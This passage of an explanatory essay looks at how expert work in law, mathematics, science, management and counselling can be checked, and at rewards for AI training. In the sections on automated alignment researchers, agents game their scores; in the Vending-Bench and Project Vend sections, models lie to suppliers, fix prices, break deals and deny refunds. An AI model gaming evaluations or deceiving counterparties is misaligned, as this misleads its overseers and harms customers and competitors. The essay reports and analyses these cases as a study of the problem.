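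Akyürek and colleagues hope their criteria will also help researchers who build rewards. A developer could use them for RL just as with the medical rubrics, but they would have the same weaknesses. Suppose a tenant in Massachusetts has just received eviction papers. State rules let her postpone the trial by two weeks if she sends the landlord a formal request for evidence within a week of the case being entered in court. A rubric might give 9 points for telling her this, 6 for explaining her possible defences and 3 for pointing her to legal aid.

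An answer that explains the defences and mentions legal aid but omits the deadline would score 9 out of 18, the same as an answer that gives only the deadline. RL would reward the two equally, even though the tenant could still read about her defences next week but would be too late to send the request. A developer could give no credit to answers that omit the deadline, but a lawyer who knows the local rules would first have to mark that criterion as essential.

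## Scientific research, from checkable proofs to the choice of problems

Some of scientists' work is among the easiest to check in any profession, and some is among the hardest. A computer can confirm every step of a mathematical proof, and another laboratory can repeat an experiment, usually for about what the original cost. But whether a paper deserves publication depends on the opinions of a few reviewers, and it may take a decade to learn whether its question was worth asking.

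### Proofs that a computer can check

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, containing solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems in mathematics and related subjects. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the model solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

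The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two relied on the same construction.

None of the three came with code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. About 45% of the manuscripts did, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians learning Lean. Lean would have rejected a proof that depended on the wrong sign.

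Lean can't check whether the theorem in the code is the theorem in the paper, just as programmers have difficulty stating the right property. Xena's example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that $a^n+b^n$ never equals $c^n$ for positive whole numbers when $n$ is 3 or more. An obvious way to write this in Lean is wrong, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and $0^3+0^3=0^3$. Lean accepts the faulty statement as well formed, although it would reject any attempted proof.

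A mathematician who knows Lean would spot that mistake in seconds, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. The company Axiom recently produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The post reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest ones carefully, and it describes the proof itself as the best evidence that the definitions are right. That makes sense, since a wrong definition would usually make the theorem false and so impossible to prove.

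Xena counted 290 theorems with Lean code in OpenAI's release and found that in around 38 cases the code did not even state the paper's main result. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. Xena reported no reason to think that any of the other theorems would fail a closer check, but nobody had yet checked many of them closely.

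Running the check usually takes little computing power. But Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 13 million lines, and checking it exhausted the memory of the author's computer. Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores.

Once a mathematician has read the statement and somebody has run the code, nobody needs to read the proof to know that it is correct. Mathematicians may still want to read it to learn why the theorem is true or to decide whether it matters.

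### Repeating an experiment

Scientists usually check an experiment by repeating it, since no program can verify the result the way Lean verifies a proof. A single positive result is weak evidence. Suppose a field tests 100 ideas, of which 10 are right, and its experiments detect a real effect 80% of the time and report a nonexistent one 5% of the time. On average, the field will announce 8 true discoveries and 4.5 false ones, so more than a third of its discoveries will be wrong. If other laboratories repeat all the successful experiments with the same error rates, about 6.4 true discoveries and 0.2 false ones will survive. About 97% of the surviving discoveries will be true, though the second round will also have discarded one or two real effects.

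*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) repeated 100 psychology experiments. Statistically significant results appeared in 97% of the original experiments but only 36% of the repeats. Some repeats may have failed because the teams ran the experiments differently, so a failed repeat doesn't necessarily show that the original result was wrong.

Scientists rarely get credit for repeating other people's work, and repeating a study in medicine or biology can take years. In machine learning, an experiment may take half an hour on one computer, which is a large part of why AI systems have made progress in that field.

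### Two committees, the same papers

Reviewers decide which papers get published. In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS measured how much these decisions depend on who the reviewers are. The organisers chose about 10% of submissions at random and sent each to two separate committees.

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report on the first experiment, which they ran as the conference's chairs. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report on the second and compare the two:

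| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees reviewed | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which they disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Share of one committee's accepted papers that the other did not accept | 49.5% | 50.6% |

In 2021 the two committees agreed to accept 99 papers and disagreed on another 203. Repeating the reviews with different people would have changed about half the list of accepted papers. Kappa was about 0.35, almost the same as the rough figure for physicians marking answers on HealthBench.

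The 23% figure slightly understates disagreement, because it counts as agreements 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing the reviews. Without those papers, the committees disagreed 26.6% of the time. But many of the disputed papers were borderline. When Beygelzimer and colleagues counted a narrow rejection by one committee and a narrow acceptance by the other as agreement, disagreement fell to 16.0%.

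Reviewers agreed least about which papers were outstanding. One committee picked 29 of the duplicated papers for special presentations and the other picked 25, but they agreed on only 3. A developer who used reviewers' top ratings to reward a model for excellent research would therefore be training it largely on noise. Averaging many reviews would help, but each review takes an expert's time.

Researchers don't know the quality of their own papers much better. They typically gave their submissions about a 70% chance of acceptance, when the true rate was about 26%. Two researchers who had written several papers together disagreed about a third of the time over which paper was better.

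Cortes and Lawrence also compared reviewers' scores for the 2014 papers with the citations those papers had received seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among 680 rejected papers they traced, it was 0.22. One rejected paper received more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and poor at identifying good ones. The evidence that they were poor at identifying good papers is weaker than it looks, because accepted papers all had fairly high scores, and a narrow range of scores tends to weaken a correlation. Citations are also a crude measure of quality, since papers are cited for fashionable topics and useful software as well as good ideas. Still, if seven years of citations barely correlate with the reviewers' scores, at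 least one of the two is a poor guide to quality.

### A conference with too many papers

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is a leading conference in theoretical computer science, where most papers consist of proofs. It received about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026. Its organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, and STOC's public list shows 1,665. If three members of the 99-person programme committee read each paper, each member would have about 50 to read, though they can pass some to outside reviewers.

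STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* blames AI, which has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The organisers worried about mediocre papers as well as the sheer number, and about speakers who couldn't answer basic questions about their own results. They adopted several experimental rules for 2027:

- Nobody may submit more than five papers.
- Submissions carry their authors' names and are public.
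- An author has to record a video explaining the work.
- Authors and reviewers may both use language models, and must disclose how.

One of the main reasons for making the papers public was to let reviewers give them to a language model without breaching confidentiality.

The most unusual rule is in STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, which require an author to appear on screen and explain the paper's main ideas for 20 to 30 minutes. Reviewers don't have to watch, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor, without considering its technical merits, so even a correct proof of an important theorem could be rejected.

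The video is meant to test an author's understanding separately from the proof. This matters because researchers go to STOC to learn from one another as well as to find out which theorems are true, and a speaker who doesn't understand a proof can't say where it might lead. Before AI, a hard proof was also good evidence that its author understood the subject, just as passing tests used to be evidence that a programmer understood the code.

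If every submission came with a proof that could be checked in Lean, reviewers could stop looking for errors, but they would still have to rank 1,665 papers by importance.

### Training models to plan research

Developers would like models to choose and design research as well as carry it out. A research plan has no answer key, so they have turned to rubrics, as in medicine. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes using language models to extract a research goal and a rubric from a published paper, which avoids the high cost of having experts write them. The model being trained receives only the goal, writes a plan, and gets a reward for meeting the rubric. In a study, human experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of the goals.

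This method has a weakness that medical rubrics mostly lack. If a language model writes the question and the rubric from the same passage, the question may reveal the answer. For example, if the goal is "reduce false claims by checking each sentence against a search engine" and one criterion is that the plan does this, a model can earn the points for that criterion by repeating the question.

*PaperGym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reduces this leakage by taking the question from a paper's goal and background and the criteria from its method and experiments. Criteria leaked in 3.7% of cases, compared with 11.9% to 34.1% in existing datasets. In training, a copy of the model that sees the rubric first teaches the model that doesn't, and then RL uses the rubric as a reward. With the same training method, models trained on *PaperGym*'s data won 58.1% of three-way comparisons, while models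 trained on an older dataset, RubricHub Science, won 28.2%.

Even without leakage, a plan scores well on the rubric for resembling the research in the paper. A cleverer plan that the researchers never thought of would score badly. The papers have also passed peer review, so the model learns little from them about ideas that looked reasonable and failed. Nobody carries out the plans, either during training or in these comparisons.

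### What happens when researchers try the ideas

Experts can judge a research idea differently once it has been carried out. In an earlier study, expert reviewers rated research ideas from a language model as more novel than ideas from human experts. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested how good the ideas were in practice. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea written by either an expert or a language model. Each researcher spent over 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper about the results. Other experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

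Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI's lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many of the measures. This is probably because reviewers can tell from a proposal whether an idea is unusual, but can't easily tell whether the method will beat a simple alternative or whether the experiment is practical.

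The ideas came from a model that is now old, and all concerned language processing, so the result may not apply to current models. The problem for training is more lasting, because these 43 outcomes took more than 4,300 hours of expert work, and RL can need thousands of scores in a single run. A reward based on reviewers' opinions of a proposal is feasible, but it would have favoured the AI's ideas.

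A cheaper approach is to train on the results of past experiments. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues collected pairs of competing ideas from published papers, and the results showing which worked better. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs, gave it a tool for searching the literature, and tested it on 1,585 pairs published after the model's training data ended. The model picked the better idea 77% of the time. On language-processing ideas it was right 64.4% of the time, while human experts were right 48.9% of the time, which is about chance. On unpublished ideas, the model was right 63.6% of the time.

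Without this training, OpenAI's o3, a stronger model for reasoning, did no better than chance, even with the same search tool. So models can apparently learn part of what researchers call taste from recorded outcomes, and the human experts may have lacked it because they had seen too few results. But the model learned to predict which of two methods scores higher on a benchmark. Judging whether the benchmark measures anything important is a separate task, and no published result answers that question.

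### Agents that run their own experiments

When experiments are quick and have a clear score, an AI agent can try its ideas instead of predicting how they will turn out. Two studies from a fellowship programme at Anthropic tested this on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. The agents were called Automated Alignment Researchers.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), published in April, gave the agents a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. A weak model teaches a stronger one, as people may one day have to teach models more capable than themselves. The question is how much of the strong model's ability survives having a poor teacher. The agents' score was the "performance gap recovered":

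$$\text{PGR}=\frac{s-w}{c-w}$$

Here $w$ is the weak teacher's performance, $c$ is the best the strong model could achieve, and $s$ is what it achieves after learning from the weak teacher. If the teacher gets 60% of questions right and the strong model could reach 80% but reaches 75%, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75.

Two human researchers spent seven days adapting four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five more days. Each could write code, submit ideas for scoring, and read the others' findings on a shared forum. They reached 0.97 after a combined 800 hours of work, which cost about $18,000.

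The agents' best method carried over well to mathematics, with a PGR of 0.94, and less well to coding, with 0.47. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics and made coding performance worse. When the researchers tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system, it brought no statistically significant improvement. They don't consider this result conclusive, because they tried only one idea with a simple scoring method, but they also note that the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they work with.

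Some agents exploited the scoring. On mathematics, one found that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and had the strong model choose that answer. On a coding task, another ran the code to see whether it worked, which the model was supposed to predict. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries.

### A broader test, with safeguards

In their August study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tried to make the results harder to fake and more likely to carry over. They chose ten failures, such as deception, leaking private information and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). For each, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways to retrain a small open model. Every attempt got about 30 minutes on one processor.

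Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. For each one, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the new method had closed. The agents' overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions:

$$S=\left(\prod_{b=1}^{k}\frac{s_b-s_b^{0}}{1-s_b^{0}}\right)^{1/k}$$

Here $k$ is the number of benchmarks, $s_b^{0}$ is the untrained model's score on benchmark $b$, and $s_b$ is its score after training. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 5% on a third would have an ordinary average of 62% but a geometric mean of only 34%. If a method made no progress on one benchmark, its overall score was zero, so an agent couldn't do well by concentrating on the easiest one.

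The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers hid a further benchmark for each failure from them entirely. On all ten failures, the top method on the agents' leaderboard also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods the researchers selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When agents had only one benchmark to optimise, their improvements did not carry over in this way.

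For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

This comparison favours the agents. The humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' best method was the highest scorer of roughly 150, so its score partly reflects luck. If 150 equally good methods each received a score with a typical random error of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high. The agents also faced weak competition on three of the seven failures, where no human idea both improved the score and passed a check that the model had kept its general abilities. Chen and colleagues acknowledge most of this and see the study as evidence for dividing the work, with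 people choosing the benchmarks and refining what the agents find.

The check on general abilities was also lenient. It disqualified a method only if the drop was too large to be due to chance, which for following precise instructions meant about 11 to 13 points. All ten reported methods passed, but instruction-following scores fell in every case, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Any one of these drops could be noise, but noise alone would have raised some scores too. The agents probably made the models somewhat worse at following instructions, by too little for the check to detect.

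A separate monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 attempts as cheating. In 26 of these, the agent retrained essentially the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating, but these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

The agents showed little originality. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods followed the approach of one 2023 paper. Starting an agent with a human researcher's idea made no difference to the final score on average. After the April study, Anthropic suggested that many cheap experiments might make up for a lack of research taste. These results fit that suggestion, at least where scores can be used to identify the ideas that work.

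Chen and colleagues also gave Claude Sonnet 5 a task closer to how a company would use such agents. It had 60 hours to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested over 50 solutions, and the best scored 65% on a set of simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. Because Sonnet 5 was optimising for that score, the 65% may overstate how well the model would behave elsewhere.

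### Why the problems needed a score

In both studies, the researchers deliberately chose problems that a computer could score. Those in the April study called their task "crisp", meaning it had clear criteria for success, and contrasted it with the fuzzier problems that make up much of alignment research. An agent that submits hundreds of ideas needs an automatic score, because no group of people could judge them all.

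Chen and colleagues give safety as a further reason. People who judge an agent's research may miss its mistakes, especially on questions where human judgement is unreliable. A benchmark at least applies the same standard to every attempt, but someone has to build it first. Their agents could do nothing about an alignment failure that nobody had noticed or measured, and the failures that matter most in future models may be of that kind. Other failures may appear only after an AI has worked on a task for days, so an agent could make only a handful of attempts instead of hundreds.

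Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could eventually train models to judge fuzzier work, such as deciding the scope of a research project. Testing those judgements would require comparing them with how the projects turned out, and a similar comparison at NeurIPS took seven years.

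## Management and the problem of separating skill from luck

Managers also make decisions whose results take years to appear, and a manager's own contribution to those results is hard to isolate. A company's success seems easier to measure than a research laboratory's, because the company reports its profit regularly and accountants mostly agree on the figure. But profit measures the performance of the whole company, and it also depends on competitors, interest rates and the previous manager's decisions.

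Suppose a chief executive officer (CEO) buys a rival and profits fall for three years. The purchase may have been a mistake, or it may have prevented a much larger fall. Nobody can rerun those years without the purchase to find out. CEOs also make few decisions of that size. Three a year for six years would total only 18, but it takes about 1,470 cases to tell a 60% success rate from a 65% one. *CEO Behavior and Firm Performance* reports that a new CEO takes three years to make a difference, so early results mostly reflect somebody else's work.

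### How much of a company's performance the CEO explains

Researchers have spent more than 50 years estimating the "CEO effect", the share of the variation in companies' performance that goes with who runs them. They usually measure performance by return on assets, which is profit as a percentage of the value of what the company owns. They remove the variation that the year, the industry and the company itself can explain, then measure how much of the rest goes with the CEO. Estimates are most often near 15%, according to *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger than Chance* (Quigley and Graffin, 2017).

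In *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects*, Fitza (2014) measured a CEO effect of 17.7% in data on large American companies from 1993 to 2012. He then replaced every company's yearly return with a random number, which removed any real CEO effect, and repeated the analysis. The measured effect still averaged 13.3%. Fitza concluded that only 3.9 to 5.0% could clearly be distinguished from chance.

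Random numbers produce a CEO effect because short averages differ by luck. If someone rolls a die four times for one CEO and four times for the next, the two averages will probably differ, and the method credits the difference to the CEOs. The size of the error is predictable. Quigley and Graffin repeated Fitza's test with 20,348 yearly results from 1,399 companies and 3,627 CEOs. Each CEO after a company's first gives the method one more average to fit, so by chance alone it should explain about

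$$\frac{3{,}627-1{,}399}{20{,}348-1}\approx 11.0\%$$

of the variation. They found 11.0%. (Fitza's figure was higher mainly because he included CEOs who served only one year.)

Quigley and Graffin argue that Fitza subtracted too much, because his random data were all noise, while real returns contain less noise that the method could wrongly attribute to CEOs. A standard statistical correction reduced the estimated CEO effect from 11.0% to zero in the random data, but only from 18.0% to 13.0% in the real data. They then used a different method, which estimates the spread between CEOs directly, and got 21.8% for the real data and 0.1% for the random data.

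Quigley and Graffin concede that neither correction accounts for lasting luck. A CEO may inherit a predecessor's successful product or, like Mary Barra at General Motors, a recall that began with decisions made years before. They expect such luck to cancel out over many CEOs, since it hides real differences as often as it creates false ones. That seems wrong, because lasting luck that is unrelated to skill adds to the spread between CEOs' records. If skill had a standard deviation of 3 points and lasting luck 2, the records would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{3^2+2^2}\approx3.6$ points, and the method would attribute all of it to the CEOs.

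Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, replied that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the CEO effect is almost indistinguishable from luck whichever method one uses. Rönkkö, Maheshwaree and Schmidt (2023), in *The CEO effect and performance variation over time*, used a model in which good and bad years tend to persist. They rejected both Fitza's conclusion and some much larger estimates of the CEO effect.

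Even by Quigley and Graffin's figures, profit is a poor guide to an individual CEO's skill. Their estimates imply that CEOs at the same company differ by a standard deviation of 3.7 points of return on assets, while a single year's luck has a standard deviation of 5.7 points. A CEO who is 3.7 points better than their predecessor would have the worse record about a third of the time if a board compared one year of each, and 15% of the time if it compared five years of each. Luck that lasts for several years would make these errors more likely.

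That may be why past results help so little in forecasting. Shimao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the CEO Effect Through a Machine Learning Lens*, trained models to predict the performance of 1,245 companies. Adding information about the CEO did not substantially improve predictions on data the models had not seen. CEOs could still matter a great deal, because their effect may be too noisy to estimate from a few years of results.

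### What happens when a CEO dies

Comparing a company before and after a change of CEO is usually misleading, because boards often replace a CEO when something else is already going wrong. A CEO's sudden death is closer to a random experiment. *Good and Bad CEOs* (Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, 2026) identifies 152 such deaths at American public companies between 1980 and 2012.

Share prices fell by an average of 1.0% in the four days around the announcement of a CEO's death, which could easily be chance. But in a tenth of cases the price fell by at least 13%, and in another tenth it rose by at least 11%. Investors apparently thought that some companies had lost an excellent CEO and that others would be better off with the successor. When a young founder died, the price fell by 5.9% on average, and when an old founder died, it rose by 7.0%.

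Investors' reactions predicted later failures. Over the following three years, the third of companies with the worst price reactions failed 8.5 percentage points more often than similar companies, while the third with the best reactions failed 5.7 points less often. This is good evidence that individual CEOs matter, but a board can't use the method to judge a CEO it is thinking of keeping.

Koren, Orban and colleagues found smaller effects in *CEOs and Firm Performance* (2025), which used data on every company in Hungary. To measure how large a difference noise alone would produce, they invented CEO changes and assigned them at random to companies whose CEO had stayed. They then compared these with real changes. They estimated that a CEO who is better than the last one raises performance by 3%, and a worse one lowers it by 2%.

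### An experiment in Indian textile factories

Managers are easier to judge by what they do every day. In 2008, the economist Nicholas Bloom and four colleagues began a randomised trial with 17 textile firms around Mumbai that together ran 28 plants. J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India* describes factories with dirty floors and disorganised stores of yarn. Faults such as oil stains and broken threads were so common that 19% of the workforce did nothing but check and mend cloth.

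Consultants spent about a month measuring every plant's performance and recommending changes. They then spent four more months helping 11 of the firms adopt 38 standard practices, such as recording defects by type, reviewing the records daily and servicing machines before they broke down. The other firms received the recommendations but not this help.

Quality defects fell by about half in the plants that received help, and output rose by 9.4%. Productivity, which compares output with the labour, materials and equipment used, rose by 16.6% within a year. These changes increased each plant's annual profit by an estimated $325,000. Over the next three years, the firms that had received help opened more new plants than the others.

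The size of the gain is uncertain because the study covered only 17 firms. It is easier to believe that the firms did gain, because several measures that the consultants had set out to change improved. Many of the owners had never heard of the less common practices and doubted that the familiar ones would be profitable, which may be why competition hadn't already forced them to adopt these practices.

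*Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) follows up on the experiment nine years later. The original plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, often because a manager had left or the directors had no time. A large gap remained between these plants and the comparison group. Practices had spread between plants of the same firm, but rarely from one firm to another.

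The trial covers the part of management that resembles software testing, in that an outsider can see whether a factory keeps a record of defects, and the effect on the cloth appears within months. The trial does not help in judging whether the owners should be making cloth.

### Managing people whose output nobody can measure

Companies have to supervise work they can't measure, including the work of their own managers. In *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (1979), the management scholar William Ouchi argued that the right way to supervise work depends on whether a company can measure the result and whether it knows which actions lead to a good one. In a tin can factory, a supervisor knows the right steps and can watch whether workers follow them. In a clothes boutique, nobody can write down how to choose stock well, but the owner can count the sales.

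A research laboratory can use neither method. Ouchi argued that such organisations rely on what he called a clan. They select people carefully, spend years teaching them shared values and habits, and then largely trust them. Doctors and lawyers train their juniors in much the same way. The method is slow and expensive, and, as with agreement among experts, the whole group may share a mistake.

A tempting alternative is to pay for whatever part of the work can be measured. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed why this can be worse than paying a flat salary. Suppose a shop manager has ten spare hours a week to divide between selling, which the company can measure, and training staff, which it can't. If $s$ is the hours spent selling and $t$ the hours spent training, the value to the company in thousands of dollars a year is

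$$V=60\sqrt{s}+60\sqrt{t}$$

Because of the square roots, each extra hour on either task adds less than the one before. On a flat salary, a manager with no preference between the tasks will follow the company's wishes and spend five hours on each, which is worth 134 + 134 = 268. Now the company adds a small commission on sales. Every hour moved from training to selling earns the manager more, so the manager spends all ten hours selling. Sales rise 41%, from 134 to 190, which will look very good in a report. But the total value of the manager's work falls 29%, from 268 to 190.

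The commission might also make the manager work harder, but in this example it would have to raise the ten hours to 20 before the company got back to 268. Holmström and Milgrom conclude that when important work can't be measured, weak incentives or none may be best, even for the part of the job that can be measured. A company can also split the job and pay a commission only to people who do nothing but sell.

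The result depends on the two tasks competing for the same hours and on the manager being willing to do some work without a bonus. Rubric training had a similar effect on the medical models, whose answers became more complete but less accurate.

### Businesses inside a computer

A simulated business avoids several of these difficulties. A computer can run a year of trading in hours, start the same year again, and report the final bank balance as a score.

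Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, built the best-known example, Vending-Bench. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which an agent manages a vending machine for a simulated year. It orders stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers who may try to cheat it, and deals with late deliveries and demands for refunds. The score is the average final balance across five runs.

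Models soon did well on the original version. IntuitionLabs reports that Gemini Pro and Grok 4 earned thousands of dollars on average, compared with a human baseline of $844. But results varied widely between runs, and some agents broke down after a long series of events. If results still vary that much, five runs won't reliably distinguish between two models of similar ability.

In Vending-Bench Arena, a competitive version of Vending-Bench, several models run rival vending machines and can email one another. Andon Labs tested Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 on it in the summer of 2026. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes Sol as the winner. Both could be right if Sol won more runs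 and Opus 5 won by larger amounts.

The balance does not show how the models earned it. Opus 5 invented quotes from rival suppliers to get lower prices. It also broke 11 truces with its competitors, while Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. At one point it recognised that fixing prices could break American competition law, but it later proposed similar arrangements. It paid customers $8.54 in refunds over six runs, while Sol paid $655. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring customers' emails would save money and carried no clear penalty.

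Opus 5 was right about the penalty. If both models received similar complaints, refusing refunds gained Opus 5 about $108 a run, or 1% of its final balance. A real company that treated customers this way would lose some of them and might end up in court. The simulated year ends before either can happen, unless its designers have included it. The instructions also tell the agent to do whatever it takes to maximise its balance, which may explain some of this conduct.

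Better behaviour doesn't raise a model's score on Vending-Bench, a business simulation scored by final balance. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 joined fewer price cartels than earlier Claude models and showed none of the deception seen in them, but it earned less. Its honesty may not explain the lower earnings, since it also did worse on another of the company's benchmarks. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the next model, Claude Fable 5, returned to the earlier behaviour. It lied to a supplier about a cheaper offer, and formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. A developer who used the final balance as a reward in RL would be training models to lie and fix prices.

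### Shops and cafés run by AI

AI managers have done much worse with real customers than with simulated ones. In Project Vend, which began in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let a Claude agent run a small shop in Anthropic's office. IntuitionLabs reports that the shop lost money at first, partly because a customer posing as a "legal influencer" talked the agent into discounts and free tungsten cubes. A similar kiosk at the *Wall Street Journal* had a second agent acting as CEO. Futurism reports that the kiosk started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and soon went broke.

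Andon Labs then moved on to whole businesses. A lead agent directs others that handle purchasing, logistics and customer messages, while people do the physical work (Fortune, 2026). The agents wrote job advertisements, interviewed applicants by phone and made offers.

In San Francisco, an AI agent called Luna received $100,000, a three-year lease and instructions to make a profit. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. In September, five months after the opening, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) cited a reporter's account that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast.

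Luna's management of people was uneven too. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Many human managers would have dismissed the employee sooner. But Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it had written, and somebody had to remind it.

The case that has attracted the most attention is a café in Stockholm, which an agent called Mona, running on Google's Gemini, opened in mid-April 2026 with a budget of $21,000. Mona arranged the electricity, the internet connection and a permit for outdoor tables. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late for the baristas to make sandwiches. In *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*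 (Landymore, 2026), Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs attributes the excess orders to the agent's limited memory. Once an old order dropped out of the text available to the model, Mona could no longer take it into account.

By 12 May the café had taken in $5,700 and spent over $16,000. According to Landymore's headline, the AI was driving it out of business. Three days later, PYMNTS published *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). Both had little evidence for their conclusions, since a new café has high initial costs and may also attract customers curious about its AI manager.

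The results since then have been poor. In November, Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, the cost of running the model was at least as much as the café's revenue. Ten purchases would have to average $20 each to match the roughly $200 a day the café took in its first weeks.

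The gloves and the bread were plainly bad management, as anyone could see without waiting for the accounts. But the lack of customers doesn't show that AI can't yet run a café, because a good human manager might also have failed with the same street, rent or idea. To find out whether AI does worse than people, Andon Labs would need to give some cafés to people and others to AI. If 80% of the cafés run by people survived and 60% of those run by AI did, it would take about 80 of each to detect the difference reliably. At $21,000 per café, that would cost about $3.4 million.

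## Counselling, where the client's approval can mislead

Therapists get far more feedback than chief executives. They see many clients, most of whom can say how they feel at the end of a session. But a session can leave a client feeling better without helping with the problem that brought them in, and a useful session can leave them feeling worse.

Suppose a man is so afraid of speaking in meetings that he may lose his job. One therapist listens warmly while he complains about his boss. Another persuades him to speak at his next meeting, and he goes home dreading it. If he rated both sessions that evening, he would probably give the first one a higher score.

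### What could score a session

Clients' ratings are still useful because, as Jaeken, Zech and colleagues (2017) note in *Helpers' Self-Assessment Biases Before and after Helping Skills Training*, they predict the success of therapy better than outside judges' ratings do. But clients can't know how they would have done with a different therapist, and it is hard for them to tell at the time whether they are being helped or only comforted.

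A symptom questionnaire that the client fills in over several weeks is closer to an outcome measure. A common one for depression is the PHQ-9, in which the person rates how often nine problems have bothered them, giving a score from 0 to 27. But scores also change without treatment. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* reports a small London trial in which some patients on a waiting list for therapy used a chatbot called Wysa and others did not. Their depression scores changed by almost the same amount, an average of 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without. Without the comparison group, readers might have credited the chatbot with the change.

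Questionnaires also miss some of what patients experience. *Deterioration in mental health*, which drew on patients' accounts, found that getting worse can mean feeling utterly depleted or struggling to function, sometimes with no change in symptoms.

A second therapist can judge a recording or transcript. In cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps people change unhelpful thoughts and habits, the usual scoring form is the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, which rates 11 skills from 0 to 6. *TherapyGym* (Huang, Chbeir and colleagues, 2026) cites a reliability of 0.59 for sessions with human therapists, where 1 would be perfect. In the study's own test, two CBT practitioners scored the same chatbot sessions, and their agreement beyond chance averaged 0.52. It was highest for pacing (0.72) and lowest for guided discovery (0.23), which means asking questions that lead clients to their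 own conclusions. The practitioners overlapped on only a fifth of the 116 sessions, so the figures for single skills are rough.

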